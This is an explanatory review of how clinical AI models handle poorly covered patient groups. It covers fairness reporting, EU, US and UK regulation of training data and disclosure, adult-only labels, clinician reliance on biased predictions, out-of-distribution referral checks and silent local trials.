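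Some of the variation may come from the scoring, because Partheniadis and colleagues gave credit for an item only if a paper met every applicable part of it. More importantly, a paper can score well overall and still omit any discussion of patient groups. Of the oesophageal studies, 97% described how they built their models, but only 17% considered fairness. None of the 17 studies in *Risk prediction models for postoperative infections in patients with hip fractures* reported health inequalities or methods to address fairness. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, 8 of 121 studies reported performance by group or tried to reduce bias, another 8 acknowledged possible disparities without testing for them, and 105 did not mention equity. A hospital that wants to know about a coverage gap should therefore look for subgroup results and ignore the total score.

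### Small groups and local categories

Full disclosure can conflict with privacy. In the invented skin dataset, publishing the ages and years of diagnosis of the 14 people with skin types V–VI and cancer could identify some of them. Alderman and colleagues point out that revealing a person's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution in some countries. They recommend giving group totals instead of individual records when individuals could be at risk.

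If a table gives the total number of patients and the number in every group but one, anyone can find the hidden number by subtraction. To prevent this, the curator would have to hide a second number or merge two groups, and merging makes the gap harder to see.

When a curator leaves information out of a dataset, readers need to know why. *Structuring Variability in Human Gait Datasets*, a review of recordings of how people walk, recommends distinguishing between information that nobody collected, information that curators collected but did not release, and information they withheld for ethical reasons. This distinction is useful for clinical data too. If a hospital holds patients' ethnicity but can't release it, a developer can ask the hospital to test the model by ethnicity and return only the results, but that test is impossible if nobody collected the information.

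Categories also differ in meaning and relevance between countries. Caste affects health in some countries and is irrelevant in others, so Alderman and colleagues chose not to prescribe a list of attributes. The Singapore eye-screening study reported results separately for Chinese, Indian and Malay patients, whom the American system would have merged into a single "Asian" category. Even within one system, researchers use the terms inconsistently. Ong and colleagues found that only 10 of the 41 papers with National Institutes of Health funding that reported race used the institutes' own terminology. A curator can reduce the confusion by keeping the original categories and publishing the rules for merging them.

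### Documents that go out of date

A disclosure describes one version of a model and one set of patients, and both change. STANDING Together asks curators to record known or expected changes over time, such as a new laboratory test or scanner. Developers often don't do the same for models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), which covers AI in general, reports that developers rarely revise the documentation to match major updates.

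Several groups have proposed documents that are easier to update. *TechOps* describes a split between people who favour a fixed description at one point in time and those who favour evolving documents or interactive dashboards. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) compares public model cards with a draft standard and proposes updating the templates themselves. Better templates may help developers remember what to include, but someone still has to supply new information about patients.

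A hospital could supply some of those facts automatically. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) proposes MedLog, a record of each use of a model. Each entry would identify the model's version, the user and the input data, and link to the model card and datasheet. With this log, the skin clinic could count how often staff had used the model on patients with types V–VI despite the instruction not to. It could also find everyone assessed by a version that later proved faulty. The log would contain sensitive information about patients and staff, so it would need at least as much protection as the medical record.

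After a missed cancer, investigators need to know what the disclosure said on the day the doctor used the model, and that record is lost if each update replaces the old text. Keeping dated versions, each with a short note of what changed, would preserve the record while still allowing continual updates.

### Whose problem a listed limitation becomes

A list of limitations can protect its writer more than the patient. Suppose the developer of the skin model sells it for use on all adults and adds, on page 30, that there is too little evidence for skin types V–VI. If the model misses a melanoma on dark skin, the developer can say it warned the clinic. What the law requires of manufacturers and whether doctors act on such warnings are separate questions.

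STANDING Together partly guards against this. Alderman and colleagues accept that reducing a risk usually takes several organisations, but they make the developer specifically responsible for addressing it and for planning monitoring before release. But their recommendations are voluntary unless a regulator, funder or journal adopts them, and a developer can write a plan without carrying it out.

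One way to judge a disclosure is to check whether it pairs each limitation with an action and assigns that action to someone who can take it. A nurse can record a patient's skin type and arrange a dermatology appointment, but can't collect 100 photographs of melanoma on dark skin, check a vendor's labels or retrain a model. A developer who leaves those last three tasks to "users" has disclosed the gap without taking responsibility for it.

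## What the law requires and what manufacturers disclose

Device law in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom mainly requires that the evidence for a clinical model suit the patients the manufacturer intends it for. It does not require the model's data to cover every kind of patient. A manufacturer with a coverage gap can therefore either collect more data or narrow the intended use, and narrowing is usually cheaper.

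Some of the best-known rules are not yet binding. The European rule on representative data is law, but it will not apply to medical devices before August 2028 and may never apply to them. The main American guidance on AI devices is still a draft.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force in August 2024. Its most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and that product needs outside assessment before sale. Most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients fits this description.

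As reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the current text of Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data for such systems to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose. Manufacturers must also make the data complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The data must have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system is intended for. They must also reflect the setting where it will be used, so records from one city's specialist centre may not be enough for a model sold to rural clinics. A manufacturer may combine several datasets to meet these requirements.

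The Commission's summary, which has no legal force, is stricter than the article. It calls for data that are "relevant, representative, and free of errors", and hardly any clinical dataset would meet that standard.

The article requires data to be "sufficiently" representative, but free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". A manufacturer that found it too expensive to recruit dark-skinned patients would therefore have to argue that its data were sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, not just that it had done its best. A recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of the Act) extends the same standard to labels, so a dataset with enough patients might still fall short if its labels are poor.

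The Act does not put a number on "sufficiently". Technical standards may eventually help, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In the meantime, the European Commission's non-binding guidance, *MDCG 2025-6* (2025), explains how the AI Act and device law fit together. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, it calls for datasets that are sufficiently representative of the target population, and it also covers how manufacturers select patients for a performance study and decide how many to include.

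### Whether Article 10 permits a declared gap

The developer of the hypothetical skin-lesion model had photographs of only 14 cancers on skin of types V–VI. Whether that would be lawful seems to depend on how the developer describes the model's intended use.

| Intended use | Likely position under Article 10 |
|---|---|
| All adults at skin clinics | Not compliant, because the data are too thin for a group the developer means to serve |
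| All adults at skin clinics, with a warning about types V–VI | Still not compliant, because the warning leaves types V–VI within the intended use |
| Adults with skin of types I–II only | Probably compliant, if the data for types I–II are good enough |

No court has tested this reading, because the article does not yet apply to medical devices. Other parts of the article partly support it, because they require manufacturers to identify data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. The text does not limit the remedy to collecting more data, so manufacturers appear to be free to narrow the intended use instead.

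But manufacturers must also look for biases likely to affect health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them. A developer that excluded dark-skinned patients merely to save money might struggle to defend that as appropriate. Excluding men from a breast cancer tool would be much easier to defend.

Article 10 is more permissive than the ethical case for selective deployment. It sets none of Vandersluis and Savulescu's conditions for excluding a group, such as public reasons and a plan to end the exclusion. A manufacturer could leave the same group out of every version of a product for 20 years and still comply.

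### Performance by group in the instructions

Under Article 13, a high-risk system must come with instructions for "deployers", the Act's word for hospitals and others who use it. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists the required contents, which include the system's intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. "When appropriate", manufacturers must also describe their datasets and report how well the system performs for specific groups on whom it is meant to be used.

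This duty is limited because the article does not define "when appropriate" and the duty covers only groups within the intended use. If the skin model's label covered types I–II alone, the developer would not have to publish that the model found two of three cancers in types V–VI, even though a doctor considering it for a dark-skinned patient would want to know that.

Another item in Article 13 may partly fill this gap. It requires the instructions to describe foreseeable circumstances that could endanger health, including foreseeable misuse. Many clinics do not record skin type, so a developer should expect some of them to use the model on patients of every skin type. Article 13 therefore seems to require a warning about types V–VI, but not a sensitivity figure.

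Until Article 13 applies, manufacturers follow the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices. It requires them to name the intended patient groups and any contraindications (circumstances in which doctors should not use the device) in the instructions. It does not specifically require them to report an AI model's accuracy by age, sex or ethnicity.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

Nobody can test a model by ethnicity without data on ethnicity. EU data protection law treats ethnicity and health as special categories, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. Age and sex are not special categories. The European Union added a new Article 4a to the AI Act in July 2026, replacing an earlier provision in Article 10. Under it, manufacturers of high-risk systems may process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, if they meet six conditions:

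1. other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
2. technical limits prevent reuse, and security measures include replacing names with codes
3. only authorised people have access, and the manufacturer documents that access
4. no other party receives or sees the data
5. the manufacturer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or when the retention period ends if that comes first
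6. its records explain why the processing was necessary

The first condition should not be much of an obstacle to testing a small group, since synthetic patients are a poor substitute for real ones. The fourth is harder to meet, because testing a small group often means pooling cases from several hospitals, and Article 4a does not allow a manufacturer to pass such data on. Hospitals could instead run the model themselves and return only totals. The article also lets hospitals process sensitive data to look for bias, although it does not oblige them to.

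A developer that corrects a bias in version 1 and then deletes the ethnicity data will need to obtain the data again to check version 2. Article 4a provides no legal ground for keeping the data after the correction, but the developer may have another ground, such as patients' consent.

Manufacturers can already rely on Article 4a, two years before Article 10 applies to their devices. This is meant to give them time to prepare. But permission to use data does not help where nobody has the data. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* (Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) points out that some countries prohibit collecting data on race and ethnicity.

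### When the European rules will apply

High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, were due to apply on 2 August 2027 but will now apply a year later, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Article 4a on sensitive data becomes available |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law |
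| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to decide which AI Act duties it can limit because product law gives equal protection |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 10 and 13 start to apply to medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The decision due in August 2027 could affect both articles, since the Commission may limit duties under Articles 9 to 15, but only where other law protects health, safety or fundamental rights at least as well. Device law has no rule on the make-up of training data as specific as Article 10, so the case for limiting that article looks weak.

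Older products are a bigger exception. A manufacturer that lawfully sells even one unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. The 2030 deadline may end this exemption for some devices sold to public hospitals, depending on whether those hospitals count as public authorities.

This exception could discourage companies from improving old models. If a company retrains an old model on photographs of dark skin and regulators treat the retraining as a significant design change, the company will have to bring the whole product up to the new standard. It can avoid this requirement by leaving the gap in the training data. The regulation does not settle whether retraining counts as a significant design change.

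Most of these rules may end up not applying to medical devices. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate reform of device law, which aims to reduce the regulatory burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025). Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the proposal would move devices to a different list in the AI Act. High-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if the Commission adopted a further act to that effect. The law firm Gleiss Lutz notes that the Commission would have to take those requirements into account when writing any such act.

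Parliament and the EU's member governments declined to make this move when they agreed the July regulation, so devices are still on the stricter list. The separate reform is still going through Parliament, whose public health committee voted on it on 3 December 2026. According to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from testing devices, which is a reason to read the warning with some care, but the exemptions are evidently still possible. The committee's vote does not change the law, because Parliament and the governments still have to agree on a final text.

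### The FDA's draft guidance

In the United States, a manufacturer states which patients a device is for in its "indications for use", and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the device for that use. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. But for a poorly covered group, the most important comparison is between the model and the care those patients would otherwise get. If the older device was never tested on dark skin, equivalence to it is little evidence that the new one works well on dark skin.

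The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft marked "Not for Implementation", is the agency's most detailed statement on AI devices. It recommends test data that reflect the intended-use population, with results broken down by characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity. It also recommends that labelling describe a model's data, performance and known limitations. Its appendices include an example model card and an example public 510(k) summary that contains one.

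The FDA has not finalized the draft and has put the final version on the "B-list" of its planned guidance, which is for documents it intends to publish as resources permit. Even the final version would consist of recommendations, and a manufacturer could satisfy the FDA another way.

Some clinical models never reach the FDA. Gichoya and colleagues cite Epic's sepsis model, which missed 67% of cases when outsiders tested it. Epic had packaged the model as decision support that did not count as a device, so the FDA did not review it, although 180 customers representing hundreds of hospitals were using it.

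### The health IT certification rule

A different American rule does reach such models. The government certifies electronic health record software, and hospitals have financial reasons to buy certified products. Under a rule from January 2024, a developer that supplies a predictive tool with certified software must let users see a set of facts about it. These include:

- populations and situations for which the developer cautions against using the tool
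- who was included in and excluded from the training data, and how representative those data are
- whether the tool uses characteristics such as race or age as inputs
- how the developer assessed validity and fairness, both on its own data and on outside data

If a developer has no external test results, the software must indicate that they are missing. This requirement is close to the STANDING Together recommendations but, unlike them, is a condition of certification. But the developer only has to disclose the facts, however bad they are, and only to the software's users. It does not have to supply the same information for tools that a hospital buys from other suppliers.

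In December 2025 the government proposed removing these "model card" requirements as part of a wider plan to reduce the burden on software developers. The requirements stay in force unless a final rule removing them takes effect. Hospitals could then still demand the same information in their contracts. Large hospitals may have the bargaining power to get it, but small rural hospitals probably do not.

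### Whether non-discrimination law restricts selective deployment

A 2024 rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits health programmes that receive federal money from using "patient care decision support tools" to discriminate on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. From May 2025, hospitals also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

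The duty to search for tools that use listed inputs, such as race or sex, misses many coverage gaps. When poor coverage harms a group, the model usually has no such input. The care-management algorithm that predicted cost did not use race, and a skin model that takes a photograph has no input for it. The general prohibition still applies to these tools, but a hospital that searched only for the listed inputs would not find them.

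Selective deployment raises the opposite problem, because a hospital deliberately treats groups differently. The rule does not ban this outright. A hospital that withholds a breast cancer tool from men has a medical reason. Excluding patients by race would be much harder to defend, since American courts examine explicit racial classifications very strictly. Excluding patients by measured skin type is easier to defend, because pigment changes what the camera records and race is only a rough guide to pigment. Extra review by a dermatologist would be safer still, because it gives the poorly covered group more care instead of less.

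In explaining the rule, the government listed factors it may consider when judging whether a hospital made reasonable efforts, including whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended and whether the developer had supplied information about possible discrimination. A hospital that ignored a clear warning about types V–VI would be in a worse position than one that received no warning.

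Federal enforcement priorities may discourage disclosure. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases of disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than another. A typical example is a model released for all patients that fails dark-skinned patients without disclosing it. Openly excluding patients by race is intentional different treatment, and the order does not lower the priority of those cases. A cautious hospital lawyer might therefore prefer an undisclosed gap to a declared exclusion, even where the exclusion is safer for patients.

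### The United Kingdom

Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 derive from older European directives and contain no equivalent of Article 10. They also put some software in the lowest risk class, which lets manufacturers certify it themselves, whereas current EU rules would require an outside assessment. Northern Ireland follows EU device law. Great Britain also accepts many devices approved under EU rules, so those rules influence what British hospitals can buy.

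Britain regulates data for medical AI mostly through guidance. In 2021 the UK regulator, the FDA and Health Canada published ten voluntary principles for machine learning in medical devices, including that study participants and datasets should represent the intended patient population. Since June 2025, binding rules have required manufacturers to monitor their devices more closely after sale, which could reveal a gap in the data after patients have encountered it.

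The Equality Act 2010 also requires public hospitals in Britain to consider how their decisions, including decisions to buy a model, affect people of different races, sexes and ages. They must consider a gap in the model's training data, but the Act doesn't require them to reach a particular decision.

### What manufacturers publish

The FDA posts a public summary for most devices it authorises, so researchers can count what manufacturers disclose. Europe has no comparable source for most AI software, because EU device law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest risk class.

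*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, by Windecker and colleagues, is the largest count, covering 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (55.9%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24.1%), and gave no clear information for the other 180. Of the 505 devices with a study, only 41 had a prospective one and 12 a randomised one. Sex-specific data were available for 145 of the 505, and results or other information on age groups for 117.

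Those last two figures are 28.7% and 23.2% of the devices with a study, but 16% and 13% of all 903 devices. For a hospital choosing among everything on the market, the smaller percentages are the relevant ones.

Two other reviews covered nearly identical sets of devices. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) covered 692, and *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin and colleagues, 2025) covered 691. Gichoya and colleagues also cite an older review of 151 imaging products.

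| Review | Devices | Share of all devices with the information |
|---|---|---|
| Cited by Gichoya and colleagues | 151, cleared by November 2021 | Patient demographics 4%; validation at several institutions 34% |
| Vijaytha Muralidharan and colleagues | 692, up to 2023 | Age 18.4%; race or ethnicity 3.6% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, up to July 2023 | Demographic information 4.5% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, up to August 2024 | Data by sex 16%; age groups 13% |

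The second and third rows are hard to reconcile. If 18.4% of summaries gave patients' ages, far more than 4.5% contained some demographic information. The reviewers presumably used different definitions, perhaps because one team counted an age range and the other required a fuller description. These figures therefore can't show whether reporting improved between 2021 and 2024. They do consistently show that most summaries omit most of what a doctor would need, and that race is the attribute most often missing.

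A manufacturer may have run a subgroup analysis even if it is missing from its 510(k) summary. Companies send the FDA much more than it publishes, and some later report subgroup results in journals, although most of the studies that Walston and colleagues reviewed did not report them. If a manufacturer relied on clinical tests, US rules require its 510(k) summary to describe the people on whom it tested the device, where applicable. A manufacturer that tested its software on archived scans may think this requirement does not apply.

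Few manufacturers could supply the missing information from clinical trials. Serra-Burriel, Locher and Vokinger (2023) note in *Development Pipeline and Geographic Representation of Trials* that most AI devices are cleared without a trial. Of the 2,517 registered AI device trials they found with a known location, 97% took place in a single country, most often China. Even a well-run trial may therefore provide little information about the "geographical setting" that Article 10 requires European manufacturers to consider.

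### Adults-only labels

Doctors have long accepted age limits, one kind of declared gap in demographic coverage. Few people would call the age limit on Lunit's chest X-ray program unjust, but a label reading "for light skin only" would cause an outcry.

There are some good reasons for the difference. Age is on nearly every medical record, so staff can apply the limit. Children's bodies differ from adults' in well-understood ways, such as the size of the thymus. Everyone is a child for a time, so an age limit does not permanently divide people into those who benefit and those who don't. British law partly reflects this attitude, since the Equality Act's ban on age discrimination in services does not protect people under 18.

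People can also accept a gap too easily because it is familiar. Erdman and colleagues reported that only 17% of AI devices authorised in the United States are labelled for children. Some of the others may be for diseases that children rarely get, but that can't explain the shortage in general imaging. An age limit gives a manufacturer no reason to find out the age below which the model stops working. In the Korean test of Lunit's program, that age seemed to be far below the one on the label.

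"Adult" has no fixed meaning. The FDA counts device patients as paediatric until their 22nd birthday, so a 20-year-old may be a child on an American label and an adult on a European one. Giving the age in years on the label avoids this confusion.

A device's label may neither include children nor exclude them. If the label reads "for patients aged 22 and over", a doctor knows the manufacturer has set a limit. If it gives no age, the doctor can't tell whether the manufacturer tested the model on children, decided not to, or never considered them.

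## Keeping use to the patients the evidence covers

A written limit protects patients only if it changes what happens in the clinic. Staff can follow the limit, or software can enforce it. A hospital can also test the model on its own patients and restrict use where the evidence is poor.

### Whether the limit reaches the doctor

To follow a limit, a doctor has to know about it, understand it and recognise that it applies to the patient. Unclear labels make this harder. *How AI should be used in radiology* found that many commercial products have incomplete or ambiguous statements of intended use. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 213 radiology products in which only four were clearly labelled for use in children, and most had missing or unclear information about such use.

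Even a clear label may not reflect the evidence. Laborie and colleagues cite a count of 149 AI devices labelled for children in 2024. Manufacturers had validated 28 of them on data that included children and 22 on adults alone, and there was no validation information for the other 99. A doctor who followed every label could still use a model on a child that had not been validated on children.

The Paragon Health Institute, an American policy institute, doubts that doctors would check a description of the training data for each patient, since they often neglect drug labels (*Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, May 2026). With triage software they may not get the chance, because it typically runs on scans as they arrive and moves suspicious ones up the radiologist's list. The setting that controls which scans it receives therefore matters more than the manual. The American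 College of Radiology (ACR) advises departments to check whether radiologists and technologists know that AI isn't being used on children. A radiologist who doesn't know might assume that the software has checked a child's scan and found nothing urgent. There is little evidence on how often hospitals display a model's limits where staff order or read scans.

### Use outside the labelled group

ACR's *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology* (2022) warned that none of the commercial tools for prioritising scans was intended for children. It also cited a study in which children's hospitals performed just over a quarter of children's CT scans. Most of the rest presumably took place in hospitals that also treat adults and may have adult tools installed. There are therefore many opportunities for misuse, though the figure doesn't show how often it happens. The ACR also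 asks departments which adult tools they use on children, so it evidently expects that some do.

Using a model on patients the evidence doesn't cover can be risky. Laborie and colleagues reviewed 20 studies that applied unadapted adult imaging models to children, and all but two reported worse performance. Sensitivity for lung nodules was 68% to 100% in adults and 26% to 68% in children. Children aged 2 or under consistently had the worst results.

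Some clinicians may deliberately use an AI tool outside its label. In *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, a pilot survey, health professionals disagreed about whether to use AI only for its designed purpose. One pointed out that doctors already prescribe diabetes drugs for weight loss. Others thought that only the designed use was likely to have been tested. Off-label use may be reasonable if there is no better option and a radiologist reads every image anyway, but the hospital should at least record how often it happens.

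Following the limit can also harm the excluded patients, even if nobody uses the model on them. Suppose a radiologist spends 10 minutes on each scan and a child's scan is fifth in the queue, so the child waits 40 minutes. If adult-only triage software moves three adults' scans from behind the child's to the front, the child waits 70 minutes. The ACR recommends checking whether children wait longer when departments use triage software only on adults. In an interview with Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the chair of the ACR's paediatric AI working group raised the same concern about children under six if such software covered only patients aged six and over.

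### How clinicians respond to bias and disclosure

The largest experiment here tested biased predictions rather than written disclosures. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 American hospital clinicians reviewed the records and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

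About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Predictions shown | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

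Heatmaps reduced the harm that biased predictions did to clinicians' accuracy by about two points, which could be due to chance. Accuracy did not recover even though some heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

A hospital could easily miss this kind of harm. Suppose a model is biased only for a group that makes up 5% of patients. Based on the figures without heatmaps, clinicians' accuracy would fall by 11.3 points for that group and rise by 2.9 points for everyone else. Across all patients, it would rise by 0.95 × 2.9 − 0.05 × 11.3 ≈ 2.2 points.

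A plain written warning might work better, because it takes much less skill to understand "do not use on patients over 80" than to infer from a heatmap that a model misjudges older patients. Jabbour and colleagues did not test whether it would.

Other studies don't settle the question. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, found in an experiment with 28 clinicians that more explanation did not always improve trust or accuracy. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) reports that physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI system's suggestions. The researchers had not told the physicians whether the system had been validated, and think the physicians probably assumed it had been. If so, not disclosing a gap may reassure physicians.

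Information about the training data can also reassure clinicians. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025), staff who screened patients worried less about bias because the model had learned from the same data they used, which they considered representative of their patients. Their confidence may not be justified for patients from small demographic groups.

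Warnings could also make doctors too cautious. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) found over-reliance or related biases in 10 of 57 studies. In others, clinicians dismissed alerts or lost trust after seeing errors, even when the system was performing as expected. A prominent warning about one group might lead doctors to ignore good advice about others. Patients cannot be expected to enforce the limits either. Participants in *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* (2025) valued clear statements of a tool's limitations, but some expected their clinicians to explain them.

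There is little evidence that disclosing a gap changes doctors' decisions. Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning clinicians to see a limit on the model's use beside its output, only in the manual, or not at all, and then counting how often each group relied on the model for patients outside that limit.

### Rules based on patient records

Software can enforce a limit so staff don't have to remember it. The simplest method is a rule, such as not running the model on patients under 19. Staff can easily understand and check the rule, but the software can apply it only if the patient's record contains the relevant attribute.

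In the invented skin-lesion example, 1,500 of the 13,500 patients had no recorded skin type. If their mix of skin types matched that of the other patients, about 63 would have types V–VI. Blocking the model's use for all 1,500 would protect those 63 but withhold the model from the other 1,437. A better rule would require staff to record a patient's skin type before running the model.

A rule can also put the limit in the wrong place. The Korean test of Lunit's program had an age limit of 19, and a rule based on that limit would have excluded many children whose X-rays the program read fairly well.

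### Checks on each patient's data

Out-of-distribution detection can work without demographic records because it compares the patient's image or other data with the data on which the model was trained. A simplified check of a chest X-ray might work like this:

1. **Input:** A network converts the X-ray into a list of numbers describing its appearance. Suppose there are only two numbers, and they are (4, 5).
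2. **Similarity score:** The software finds the three closest training images, at (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2). The average distance to them is about 4.6, and a larger distance means less similarity.
3. **Threshold:** The developer has set a maximum distance of 2.0, because 95% of held-back images from well-covered patients score below it.
4. **Referral:** Because 4.6 is above 2.0, the software withholds the model's answer and sends the X-ray to a radiologist. An X-ray at (2, 2) would score about 1.1, so the model would assess it.

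Another method is to refer patients when the model is uncertain. For example, a developer could train five versions of a model and refer any patient whose predicted risk varies widely between versions, such as from 10% to 80%. Goetz and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from the model, which more data may reduce, from uncertainty inherent in the patient's data, such as when an image is blurred.

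They also describe conformal prediction, which gives a range of plausible answers instead of a single one. The method can guarantee that the range will include the right answer for, say, 90% of patients, but in its basic form it guarantees this only on average across all patients. If the range includes the right answer for 91% of a group that makes up 95% of patients and for 71% of everyone else, the average is still 90%.

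### How automatic checks fail

A model can be wrong about a patient whose data resemble its training data. The algorithm that predicted cost instead of need was trained on records from thousands of Black patients, so a similarity check would not have flagged their records as unusual. An oximeter reading of 94% also looks ordinary, even if the patient's true oxygen level is dangerously low. Goetz and colleagues warn that a check can fail in the same way as the model it guards, and on the patients who most need protection. For medium- and high-risk uses, they advise against relying on such methods alone.

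The threshold also affects groups differently. Suppose 9,500 patients come from a well-covered group and 500 from a poorly covered one. The table shows what might happen at three invented thresholds.

| Threshold | Well-covered patients referred | Poorly covered patients referred | Poorly covered patients the model still assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95 (1%) | 150 (30%) | 350 |
| Medium | 475 (5%) | 300 (60%) | 200 |
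| Strict | 1,900 (20%) | 425 (85%) | 75 |

At the medium threshold, patients in the poorly covered group are 12 times as likely to be referred, yet the model still assesses 200 of them. The strict threshold reduces that number to 75 but triples total referrals, from 775 to 2,325. If the hospital has time to review only 775, the other 1,550 patients will get neither a model assessment nor a prompt human review. A hospital should therefore set the threshold with its staffing in mind and monitor both errors and waiting times in each group.

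### Paragon's proposal for medical images

Paragon Health Institute proposes a voluntary version of such a check, called Digital Similarity Analysis. Before a doctor uses an AI device on an image, the software would compare the image with the device's training and test data. The comparison would take place at the manufacturer or in a private cloud, so the manufacturer would not have to publish its data. The score would combine four measures:

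- how similar the image is to the training data as a whole
- the share of training images that closely resemble it
- how similar it is to the test data as a whole
- how similar it is to the closest single test image

Similarity to the test data would matter more, because the manufacturer checked the device on those images. If the patient's image were an outlier, the doctor could decide not to use the device, validate its answer further, or use it with less confidence.

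Paragon Health Institute argues that demographic groups are too crude a basis for excluding patients. A patient from a well-covered group can still differ from the patients in the training data, and one from a poorly covered group may resemble them. This is consistent with the difference between older and younger children in the Freiburg study. Comparing each patient's data with the training data could also detect scanners that the training data didn't include, which a demographic rule would miss.

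However, Paragon has not shown that the method works. It says that developers still need to find suitable thresholds through testing, and that the device won't necessarily misread an outlier image. To protect trade secrets and limit costs, the check would compare general visual features rather than the ones the device uses. It might therefore miss a small difference that affects how the device reads an image, or flag a change in brightness that has no effect.

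The four measures also do not account for whether the device classified the similar test images correctly. If a skin model had missed every melanoma on dark skin in its test set, a new photograph of such a melanoma could still get a high similarity score. The software could also report the device's accuracy on the most similar test images, with a warning if there were too few similar images.

Using the device with less confidence is the weakest safeguard, because Jabbour and colleagues found that biased predictions misled clinicians even when heatmaps revealed the problem. Withholding the answer would be safer. Paragon presents its similarity check as an alternative to mandatory disclosure of training data, but hospitals could benefit from both. Published details of the data would help them decide whether to buy a device, and the check would help with individual patients afterwards.

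### Silent trials and repeated local testing

A hospital can learn much more from a silent evaluation, in which clinicians don't see the model's results. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes one at a children's hospital in Toronto, for a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. The model's AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original dataset but 0.50 in the silent trial, where it classified every kidney as needing surgery.

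The main problem was the image format. The original images were processed JPEG files, and the new ones were PNG files. The new patients were also younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61, but adding age and the side of the affected kidney as inputs raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised it to 0.85. The researchers then added the new data to the training set, and the model scored 0.91 in a second silent trial.

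Restricting the model to older infants would have excluded patients without fixing the fault. The second trial was also too small to rule out other gaps. Sensitivity was 100% in girls, but only six of their kidneys needed surgery, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as about 61%. The uncertainty is greater if some of the six images came from the same girl.

*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4* (2026) also recommends testing models on deliberately difficult inputs, such as images distorted by metal implants or showing unfamiliar anatomy. Developers who have archived images from poorly covered groups could test their models on those too.

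One successful silent trial is not enough, because patients, equipment and care change. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) recommends that hospitals test a model before using it and regularly afterwards. A hospital would start with past records if it had them, then run the model silently and adjust it using the new data. The paper reports that Epic, whose sepsis model performed poorly in outside tests, announced that it would adapt a new version to each hospital's patients.

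Nobody has a validated measure of how similar two populations are, and hospitals with similar patients may treat them differently. A model that performed well elsewhere therefore still needs a local test. For small patient groups, though, local tests may take years to give a clear answer.

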